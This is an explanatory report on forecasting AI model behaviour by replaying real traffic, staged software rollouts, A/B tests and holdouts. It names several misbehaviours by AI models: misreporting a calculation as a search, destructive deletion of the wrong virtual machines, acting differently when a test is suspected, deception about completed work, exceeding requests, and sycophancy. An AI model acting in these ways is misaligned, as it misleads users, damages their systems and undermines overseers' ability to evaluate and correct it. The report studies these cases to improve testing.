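OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool but presents this as a search.

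To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This would have reproduced the real rates if the test set-up had matched the real product. The rates differed, and the mismatch between the set-up and the product caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a test set-up more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

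Before a release, OpenAI mostly needs to know which problems will get worse. Its usual test uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by at least half, that test correctly predicted the direction of change in 7 of 13 cases, while replays of recorded traffic did so in 12.

The replays did less well against the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. They were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, they were closer in eight. This second comparison favours the replays, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong for categories chosen because they changed, and nobody can choose them that way before release. The researchers also made the GPT-5.4 forecasts after its release, because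 they improved their method in April 2026, but they had not yet looked at the real rates.

The replays can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. However, they already knew about the behaviour, and it was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

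Testing on real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, and a model may behave better when it can tell. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests.

### When the output is an action

Replaying a conversation is harmless as long as the new model only writes text. A coding agent can also delete files and send data, so running one on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. To avoid this, OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using a copy of the code from the time of the original session. In tests with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared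 with 50% for a perfect imitation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, uses replays of staff sessions to forecast the behavior of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. The replays indicated that seriously unwanted actions would be more frequent than with its predecessor, and monitoring showed an increase of similar size when employees used the model. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its method too much.

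Newer models may make these tests harder to trust. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replays of 54,218 coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Among tasks where neither model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, though these could include tasks where Astra suspected a test without writing it down.

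### Why replays miss users' reactions

The user in a replay was talking to the old model and never sees the new reply. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses models to find unknown failures from how users respond, but a replay contains no user responses to the new model. Some harms also build up over many replies. A 2025 update to ChatGPT made flattering answers common, and a checker may pass a single such answer even if months of flattery would harm the user.

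People may also ask a new model different things. If it gives better medical answers, more people may describe symptoms to it instead of seeing a doctor, and those conversations will not be in last month's records. What people asked changed only modestly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but these were successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a large change in a model's capabilities. A new kind of feature has no records of its own, so nobody could have replayed requests to Muse Image before Meta launched it, including requests from the abusers whom publicity attracts. These abusers also adapt when a first attempt fails, and replaying recorded requests does not reproduce that.

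For the same reason, medical researchers treat silent trials as a step towards tests with real users. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI system that ran in Britain's National Health Service with its output hidden from radiologists. This removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, but the trial therefore could not measure how strong the bias would be. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends following a silent trial with studies in which clinicians see the predictions, and then a randomised trial.

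### The privacy cost

Recorded traffic consists of things people wrote for other purposes. The maker of the email summaries would test on messages whose senders may never have used its app or agreed to its terms. ChatGPT conversations can contain medical, legal and family matters. OpenAI says it automatically removed account details and identifying information before the tests, used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and reported only totals. But a conversation about someone's illness, employer and children may identify them even without a name. The permission also means less if people left the default setting unchanged, as research on defaults suggests many would.

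Protecting privacy also makes the test less representative. OpenAI left out Temporary Chats, business accounts and people who had refused permission. A person might well choose a temporary chat for a sensitive question, so the test may miss some of the conversations where a bad answer would do the most harm.

Independent researchers have even less data to work with, because OpenAI and other developers usually cannot share private conversations with them. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to have published in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts identified which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with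 50% for guessing. People who know that strangers will read their conversations probably also avoid the most sensitive subjects.

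## Staged rollouts in software companies

A replay cannot show how people react to a new feature, so a company eventually has to try it on some of them. Large software companies usually do this in a staged rollout, which releases the feature to one group of users after another. Engineers call these groups rings, and they call the first small release a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

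### From staff to everyone

Microsoft describes how one of its large teams releases updates in rings, or successive groups of users. The team starts with colleagues, who tolerate bugs and find most of the ones that users would notice. It then adds customers who use many different parts of the product, followed by public accounts, preferably free ones, to test the update under heavier use. Large internal accounts and European customers come next, and then everyone else. The team lets the update run for a while before adding each group because some faults take hours to appear. Microsoft thinks 24 hours of this "bake time" is usually enough if it includes the busiest part of the day.

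According to Microsoft, central policies set the pace of changes to Azure, its cloud computing service, even when developers are certain that a change is harmless. The policies specify the waiting times and the measurements that must stay healthy. Changes go first to two canary regions, which are complete working regions with internal services and some invited outside customers. A pilot phase covers more kinds of hardware, and the change then spreads region by region. Azure can also send a change everywhere at once, for instance to close a critical security hole, but Microsoft describes such exceptions as very rare.

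Companies can automate the decision to stop a rollout. Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of many websites, does this for its software releases. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives an example of a stop rule. The system calculates the share of requests in the past ten minutes that ended in "error 500", the code a server returns when it fails to handle a request, and compares it with a limit set by engineers, such as 0.1%. Depending on the result, the system continues the rollout, pauses it or restores the earlier version, sometimes before staff know which service has broken. Cloudflare tests whether a rule would react in time by running it on records of past incidents.

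A limit of 0.1% catches only common failures. The email summary fault in the earlier example harmed one use in 50,000, or 0.002%. Even if every harm had produced an error code, those errors would have amounted to only a fiftieth of the limit, and the rollout would have continued through every ring.

### Why each ring needs a control group

A fixed limit works when a service normally produces almost no errors, but many other measures fluctuate on their own. Suppose the email app crashes 8% more often in the week after staff get the summaries. The summaries may be the cause, but so may a holiday, a phone update or another feature released that week. Comparing staff with customers who do not have the summaries yet would not identify the cause, because staff use the app differently.

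Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) write in *Safe Velocity* that comparing a measure before and after a release reliably reveals only changes of about 10% or more. At Microsoft, they developed a method that runs an A/B test inside every ring of a staged rollout. The groups with the old and new versions use the product over the same days, so a holiday affects both alike, and any difference too large to be chance comes from the new version. If the results are good, everyone in that ring gets the new version and a new test starts in the next ring. With enough users, such a test can detect changes of less than 1%.

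In one example, a new default view in the Android version of Word raised one of the team's main measures by about 2.5%. Ordinary daily variation hides the increase on a chart of a week with the old view followed by a week with the new one, but the new view is consistently ahead on a chart that compares two groups over the same days.

What a team can look for depends on how many people a ring contains, and Xia and colleagues recommend different conditions for each.

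| Ring | Users | Duration | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (developers and staff volunteers) | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to one week | People use the feature, and no serious fault shifts a key measure by more than about 10% |
| Internal (staff who use the product regularly) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to one week | The same limit on serious faults, and no drop in use of the product |
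| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Two to four weeks | The feature does its immediate job, and no key measure gets worse |
| Production (the general public) | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Two to four weeks or longer | The feature improves results, though the team may trade losses on some measures for gains on others |

A feature that passes every ring at the first attempt therefore takes roughly one to two and a half months. Waiting longer in a small ring adds little statistical power, because mostly the same people come back. For one crash measure in Office, a week in the dogfood ring was enough to detect a 10% change. A second week added only about 20% more users and lowered the smallest detectable change to about 8%.

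The team first checks the sizes of the two groups. If it set up equal groups but receives data from far fewer people with the new version, the comparison is invalid. The set-up may be faulty, or the new version may be failing before it can send data.

Xia and colleagues reviewed several months of staged rollouts in Office apps in 2018, with hundreds of rollouts in each ring. In the two staff rings, 35% of rollouts showed a statistically significant change in a guardrail, a measure such as crash rate or loading time that should not get worse. Of those, 79% showed it within three days and the rest within seven. Most of the changes were between 10% and 50%. The researchers estimated that a second week would have revealed a guardrail change in only another 3% of rollouts.

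In the two outside rings, about 30% of rollouts still showed a significant change in a guardrail, and most of these changes were smaller than 10%. Large effects showed up quickly in the staff rings, but smaller ones became visible only after outside users had the new version.

These figures count changes in measurements, not confirmed faults. Under the researchers' strict threshold, a measure that the new version does not affect has a 1% chance of looking significant. Even so, a team that checked 20 unaffected and unrelated measures would see at least one false alarm in about 18% of its rollouts. The researchers also believe that an ordinary staged rollout would have missed most of these changes, but they base this on their experience at Microsoft and did not run the two methods side by side.

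### Who goes first

A randomly chosen first ring avoids selection bias, but it may include a hospital or an airport that cannot tolerate a failure, and none of its members agreed to go first. Xia and colleagues add that randomly chosen users send fewer written comments than volunteers do.

Volunteers write more feedback, and their reports are more precise, but a team that relies on them can miss problems, as the trial of Word's new view showed. The view zoomed in on the text and made editing easier, and most of the volunteers who commented said they really liked it. But in the test in the same ring, only people who had created or edited a document, about 30% of users, became more active in the app. Activity fell among the rest, who only opened and read documents. People also switched to the other view within five seconds of opening a document 13% more often. The Word team redesigned the feature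 so that the new view appeared by default only for documents that the user had previously closed in that view.

In this case the volunteers who commented differed from the other volunteers, who presumably differed from the public. People also can't comment on a change they don't notice. In 2013 Microsoft changed the text colours in its Bing search engine so slightly that almost nobody could tell, and the change brought in about $10 million more a year. A harmful change could be just as hard to see. Even useful comments can go unread, as they did before a 2018 Windows 10 update that deleted people's files.

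Some companies release first to the customers whom a failure would harm least. Cloudflare starts with its own staff, then moves to customers on its free plan. This limits the damage, but free customers may not use the functions that paying customers depend on. A fault in one of those functions would then go unnoticed until the release reached paying customers, whom it would harm most. Azure tries to avoid this problem by inviting outside customers into its canary regions so that use there is more varied.

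### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated it. New versions of the program, including its AI models, went to staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Smaller files, which tell the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, did not go through these stages, because CrowdStrike uses them to respond quickly to new threats.

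At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a configuration file that crashed Windows computers when they loaded it, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, which is about 109,000 for each minute the file was available. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

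The withdrawal protected computers that came online afterwards but did not fix those that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that repairing a computer involved starting it in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and deleting the file. On 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its usual level. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was more or less complete.

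CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a program that supplied only 20 pieces of information to a type of file that could set conditions on 21. CrowdStrike had released four such files in March and April, and they did no damage because, like its test files, they accepted anything in the 21st position. The July file was the first to require a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st item that did not exist. An automatic check had approved the file because it was also written to expect 21 items. The four earlier releases therefore gave no evidence about this fault, since none contained the condition that triggered it.

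CrowdStrike concluded that it should release every such file in stages. It added canary tests, wider rings with waiting times between them, and settings that let customers choose when and where to receive the files. Staging suits this kind of fault well because the computers crashed soon after loading the file, so nobody had to recognise the harm or decide to report it. A ring of a few hundred machines would have exposed the fault. If the first ring had held one computer in 1,000, about 8,500 would have crashed.

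### Cloudflare's outages in 2025 and 2026

On 18 November 2025, many websites that use Cloudflare began showing error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a list of about 60 traits that its machine-learning model uses to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The company generated a new list every five minutes and sent it to all its machines. A change to database permissions filled the list with duplicates, which took it past a limit of 200. The software that handles web traffic could not load the list and failed.

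Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually. Each new list came from either an updated or an old part of the database, so good and bad lists alternated and the network kept recovering and failing, which led staff to suspect an attack. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but staff needed almost three more hours to stop the bad lists. Some services did not recover until 17:06, more than five and a half hours after the first errors. If only some machines had received each new list, staff could have compared them with the rest and might have found the cause much sooner.

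The outage of 5 December was shorter, lasting about 25 minutes, and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The company had begun gradually rolling out a software change to protect customers against a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change, they turned the tool off through a system that reaches the whole network within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had been in the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software for years.

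The engineers had turned the tool off with a kill switch, which quickly disables a rule that misbehaves. Nobody had ever used it on a rule of this type. Companies rely on instant switches to respond faster to problems, but using one also changes the system and can cause damage just as quickly.

Cloudflare wrote after the December outage that the changes it had planned since November would have helped but were not finished. According to *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the company published two weeks later, new software went to staff and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic rollback, while changes to settings went everywhere at once. Cloudflare conceded that it rarely needed that speed and promised to put settings through the same stages as software by the end of March 2026.

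This work led to another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task meant to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked Cloudflare to remove. Because of a bug, the task retrieved the full list of customers' own address blocks and began deleting them all. It worked through the list gradually, and when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had gone offline. The slow pace kept the other three-quarters online, but Cloudflare had no automatic rule to stop the task. The company did not restore the last blocks until more than five hours after the first deletions, partly because the quick-rollback system it was building was not yet in use. It then planned an automatic cut-off for changes that happen too fast or too widely.

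On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had completed the plan. Its new tool, Snapstone, releases changes to settings in steps, monitors the network and reverses a change if something goes wrong. In one part of the network, updates now reach free customers first. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. However, some changes to settings may still take effect instantly, because Cloudflare says only that they no longer do so "in most cases".

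A company can change how a chatbot behaves without releasing a new model, by editing settings such as its standing instructions or the filter on its answers. If the company uses staged rollouts only for new models, such an edit reaches all users at once.

### Faults that raise no alarm

The bad list of 18 November produced error pages on the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, and an automated test detected them within minutes. Some customers were still on the older version, and their websites stayed up. But the bot model gave every visitor to those sites a score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots also turned away real people. A rule that counts error codes would miss this failure, because the scores were wrong but in the correct format.

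Most mistakes by AI features do not produce error codes. A summary with the wrong date loads as quickly as a correct one, and the server records a success. The ChatGPT update that flattered users in April 2025 did harm without crashing anything. A rule that stops a rollout based on error codes would let such a feature through every stage, however long the company waited between stages.

The A/B tests that Xia and colleagues recommend can do better because they also measure what people do, but they can only catch harms that show up in people's behaviour. The Word team could count quick switches because people who disliked the new view saw it at once and changed it. The maker of the email summaries could similarly count how often people open the full message straight after reading the summary. But someone who believes a wrong summary has no reason to open the message, so a convincing mistake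 would look like a success.

Manipulative answers may even improve the measures that companies monitor during a rollout. The guardrails that Xia and colleagues list include page views, which should not fall. A chatbot that made people feel guilty for ending a conversation would probably keep them talking longer. The researchers warn against judging a feature by short-term revenue, because a company can raise it by showing more advertisements, which eventually drive users away. They also acknowledge that long-term effects are hard to estimate.

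A company can include wrong answers in its stop rules by having another model check a sample of the replies in each ring. Williams and colleagues ran such a checker on ChatGPT after release. A sample of 100,000 replies from each model would have been enough to reveal the rise in emotional reliance with GPT-5.4, since a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such comparisons. If a product gives a billion replies a day, a ring with 1% of its users would produce 100,000 in about 15 minutes. However, the checker can only count the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has described to it.

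## The ChatGPT update that passed its A/B test

OpenAI had no check for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The update passed the company's reviews, including an A/B test with real users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it praised people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

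### How OpenAI built and reviewed the update

ChatGPT is trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

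The combined version then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talking with the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks" | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
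| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No objection, but no test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

A few experts had misgivings about an update that had good test results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

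For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, a measure that had become important to the product team.

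The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review, but the warning sounds much more specific in the newspaper's version.

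Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on OpenAI's post, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the hands-on testers. The testers were right in this case, but it is unclear whether they usually are, because OpenAI has not published how often its testers dislike an update that turns out to be harmless.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It expected the change to be subtle and did not formally announce it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did post on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

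Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to them. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. This reduced much of the flattery. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI took about two days to notice the problem and about two more to undo it, with a partial fix within hours. That was quick, but the rollout had reached all of ChatGPT's users, 500 million people a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, before staff had a clear view of how the first users were faring. A pause at 1% would have limited the update to about 5 million weekly users, still enough to reveal a fault this common. If only one in 100,000 of them had complained in public, there would have been 50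 complaints.

The A/B test had already given the update to a small group, though, without raising concern. People in such a test often don't know that they have a new version. Someone who got an unusually warm answer could take it as a fair opinion of their idea, and OpenAI was mainly counting thumbs ratings and visits. The full launch helped users recognise the fault because they knew that ChatGPT had changed and could compare its answers in public.

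The rollback also left some sycophancy in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The milder flattery lasted more than four months, from GG's release until a less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived in August.

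Early signs came in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress. OpenAI therefore learned of the harm only when users, families or journalists wrote in.

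The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not measure the effect of the April update, which was live for less than a week, and some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. But they suggest that the risk was not limited to the days when the public was mocking ChatGPT's flattery.

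### Why the A/B test favoured the flattering version

Sycophancy is behaviour that wins approval, and the A/B test measured approval. The fault therefore counted as an improvement.

Adding users would not have changed this. Suppose people approve of 80% of answers from the old version and 81% from a more flattering one. By the usual rule for sample sizes, a test with 25,600 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test with a hundred times as many people is practically certain to detect it, giving the company even stronger evidence for launching the flattering version. More users reduce the effect of chance on a result, but they don't correct a measure that favors the worse version.

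The test was also a poor check on the training because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it by the same kind of rating. If training had taught the model to please people who click thumbs-up, a high score would show only that the training had worked.

OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer test might have helped if people tire of flattery, but some people may not. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o after months of use, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. The update might well have passed again in a test that ran until August and counted satisfied or returning users.

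Daily return has the same weakness. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, so the result does not show that heavy use caused the harm. Either way, a company that judges its product by how often people return would count some of its worst-off users as successes.

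Measuring the harm itself would avoid this problem, but then the size of the test would matter again. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a flattering update raised that share by a tenth, to 0.077%, an A/B test would need about 2.3 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but in April 2025 OpenAI was not yet looking for such signs.

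### Experiments on flattering AI

Researchers can detect more common effects of flattery with far fewer people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose users judge who is in the wrong. The researchers chose disputes in which the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read one reply, which either took their side or agreed with the forum.

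In the third experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. Afterwards the participants rated how right they had been, how willing they were to apologise or make amends, and what they thought of the chatbot.

The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the flattering replies, in points on a seven-point scale.

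| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the real conflicts, the flattery made people feel about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering chatbot as better and were more likely to say they would return to it. The usual A/B test records only these last two measures, and both favour the flattering version. The first two show the harm, and 800 people were enough to detect it because the researchers asked about it.

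The other variations made little difference to the harm. In one experiment, half the replies had a warm, human style and half a neutral one. In another, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. People trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but flattery shifted their judgment about as much when they thought it came from a machine. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote a message to the other person, about 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

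The experiments had no neutral chatbot. The instructions for the live conversations, given in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, told one chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty, and people who prefer praise to criticism might still prefer balanced advice to both. The team tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as agreement. The main results are also stated intentions after a single conversation, so they do not show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

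Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 AI models from several companies. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases where the forum had blamed the writer. The GPT-4o version in the test was from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

Companies that rely on A/B tests should worry that the current version of their product may already flatter people. If it does, even a test that measures flattery would detect only any flattery the update adds, and a slightly less flattering update would look like a success. OpenAI's rollback to GG, the previous version, had the same limitation because it removed only the latest increase in flattery.

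### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would also treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. In some cases, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users would try a model and give direct feedback before its release.

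Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI had publicly committed to "rigorous measurement" before it released the update without testing it for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and that OpenAI was still working on its own in April 2025.

The best evidence that OpenAI now blocks launches over behaviour came in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI then confirmed it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond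 what users had asked without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) describes the deception as the model failing to accurately report what it had done.

A model with these faults could also do well in an A/B test. If a coding agent says it has finished a job when it hasn't, a user who believes it may click thumbs-up. An agent that does more than its user asked may seem helpful until the extra work breaks something. OpenAI found the problem through alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, without needing user reports.

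OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the series, also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin using it. In 2025 the company used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop launches. OpenAI therefore appears to have kept its promise on deception, at least in this case.

The promise on personality is harder to judge. GPT-6.1 Astra scored poorly on formal tests, whereas the April 2025 update passed them and only people who had talked with it objected. OpenAI has not yet shown publicly that it would hold back a model users love if its own experts were uneasy about it. It has also had commercial reasons to release such a model. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Replies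 that encouraged emotional reliance became more common with GPT-5.4, and they are close to the kind of behaviour OpenAI had promised to watch.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be making it. The April update illustrates this concern because OpenAI itself chose the tests, saw the results and decided how much weight to give its experts.

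It is unclear whether OpenAI ever ran the opt-in alpha phase. It promised one only "in some cases", so a launch without one would not break the promise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release, but does not include a separate stage for volunteers.

An alpha phase might have caught the problems with the April update. The loudest complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who would probably sign up to test a new version and report what annoyed them. An alpha phase would have been less likely to reach people like those who emailed Altman in March. They were not annoyed by the chatbot and might have given it only praise on a feedback form.

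## Holdout groups in recommender systems

Some harm from flattery probably takes months to build up, which is longer than a short A/B test or a volunteer phase is likely to last. A holdout group can reveal this slow harm because it goes without the feature for months or years after everyone else gets it.

The email summaries, for example, might save people time in the first two weeks, but after a year some may have stopped opening their messages and come to rely on summaries that leave things out. As in an A/B test, both groups are compared over the same period, so other changes during that year affect them alike.

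Most published holdouts concern recommender systems, such as social media feeds, or the advertising that appears in feeds and search results.

### Why early and late results can differ

Companies usually decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for one or two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on evidence from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Teams may also have six- to 12-month goals, which they measure against a holdout group that received none of the new features.

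Two weeks is often too short for an effect to reach its full size. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on industry experience, gives a half-life of about a month for the effect of ranking changes on how many people use a social media platform each day. If the gap between the current effect and its final size halves every month, a two-week test captures about 28% of the final effect and a three-month test nearly 90%.

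A slow effect can also oppose a fast one. Suppose extra notifications immediately raise the time people spend in an app by 1%, then gradually lower it by 2% as people grow tired of them. If half of the remaining decline happens every 30 days, a two-week test ends with a gain of about 0.45%. The gain disappears after a month, and after a year people spend about 1% less time in the app than they would have without the extra notifications.

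Platforms have seen reversals like this. Cunningham and colleagues report the first two cases in the table, and *Evaluating for the long term* reports the third.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules, such as those against clickbait, from a random group's feed | After one month, the group was more active and saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, the group was less active |
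| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, people watched 0.5% less | After three months, people watched more than a holdout group did |
| Facebook sent people only the notifications it considered relevant | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |

In each case, a company that acted on the early result would have chosen the version that people ended up using less. But reversals may be uncommon, and people remember them because they are striking. Most of the industry participants in *Evaluating for the long term* agreed that the size of an effect often changes after the first few days of a test. They were talking about size, not direction, and they disagreed about how often such a change would alter a decision.

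All three cases also concern how much people use a product. A longer test does not help if the company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with the flattering update. In 2018, Facebook used a more direct measure to study a major change to its ranking. It surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the change with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general well-being. If half of those people were in each group, the survey could have detected an average change of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any overall effect was probably small. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations on the most vulnerable tenth of users would average only 0.01 across all users, and Facebook could have found it only by looking at that tenth separately.

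A holdout also exposes almost everyone to the harm while the company waits. If an app with 10 million users keeps 1% of them without a feature for a year, the other 9.9 million have it throughout. The company could instead give the feature to 1% for a year and withhold it from the rest. A comparison between 100,000 people and 9.9 million is about equally precise whichever group has the feature, so the second design would reveal the same slow harm while exposing far fewer people to it. But 9.9 million people would wait a year for a feature that may well be good for them.

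### How Google measured people learning to ignore ads

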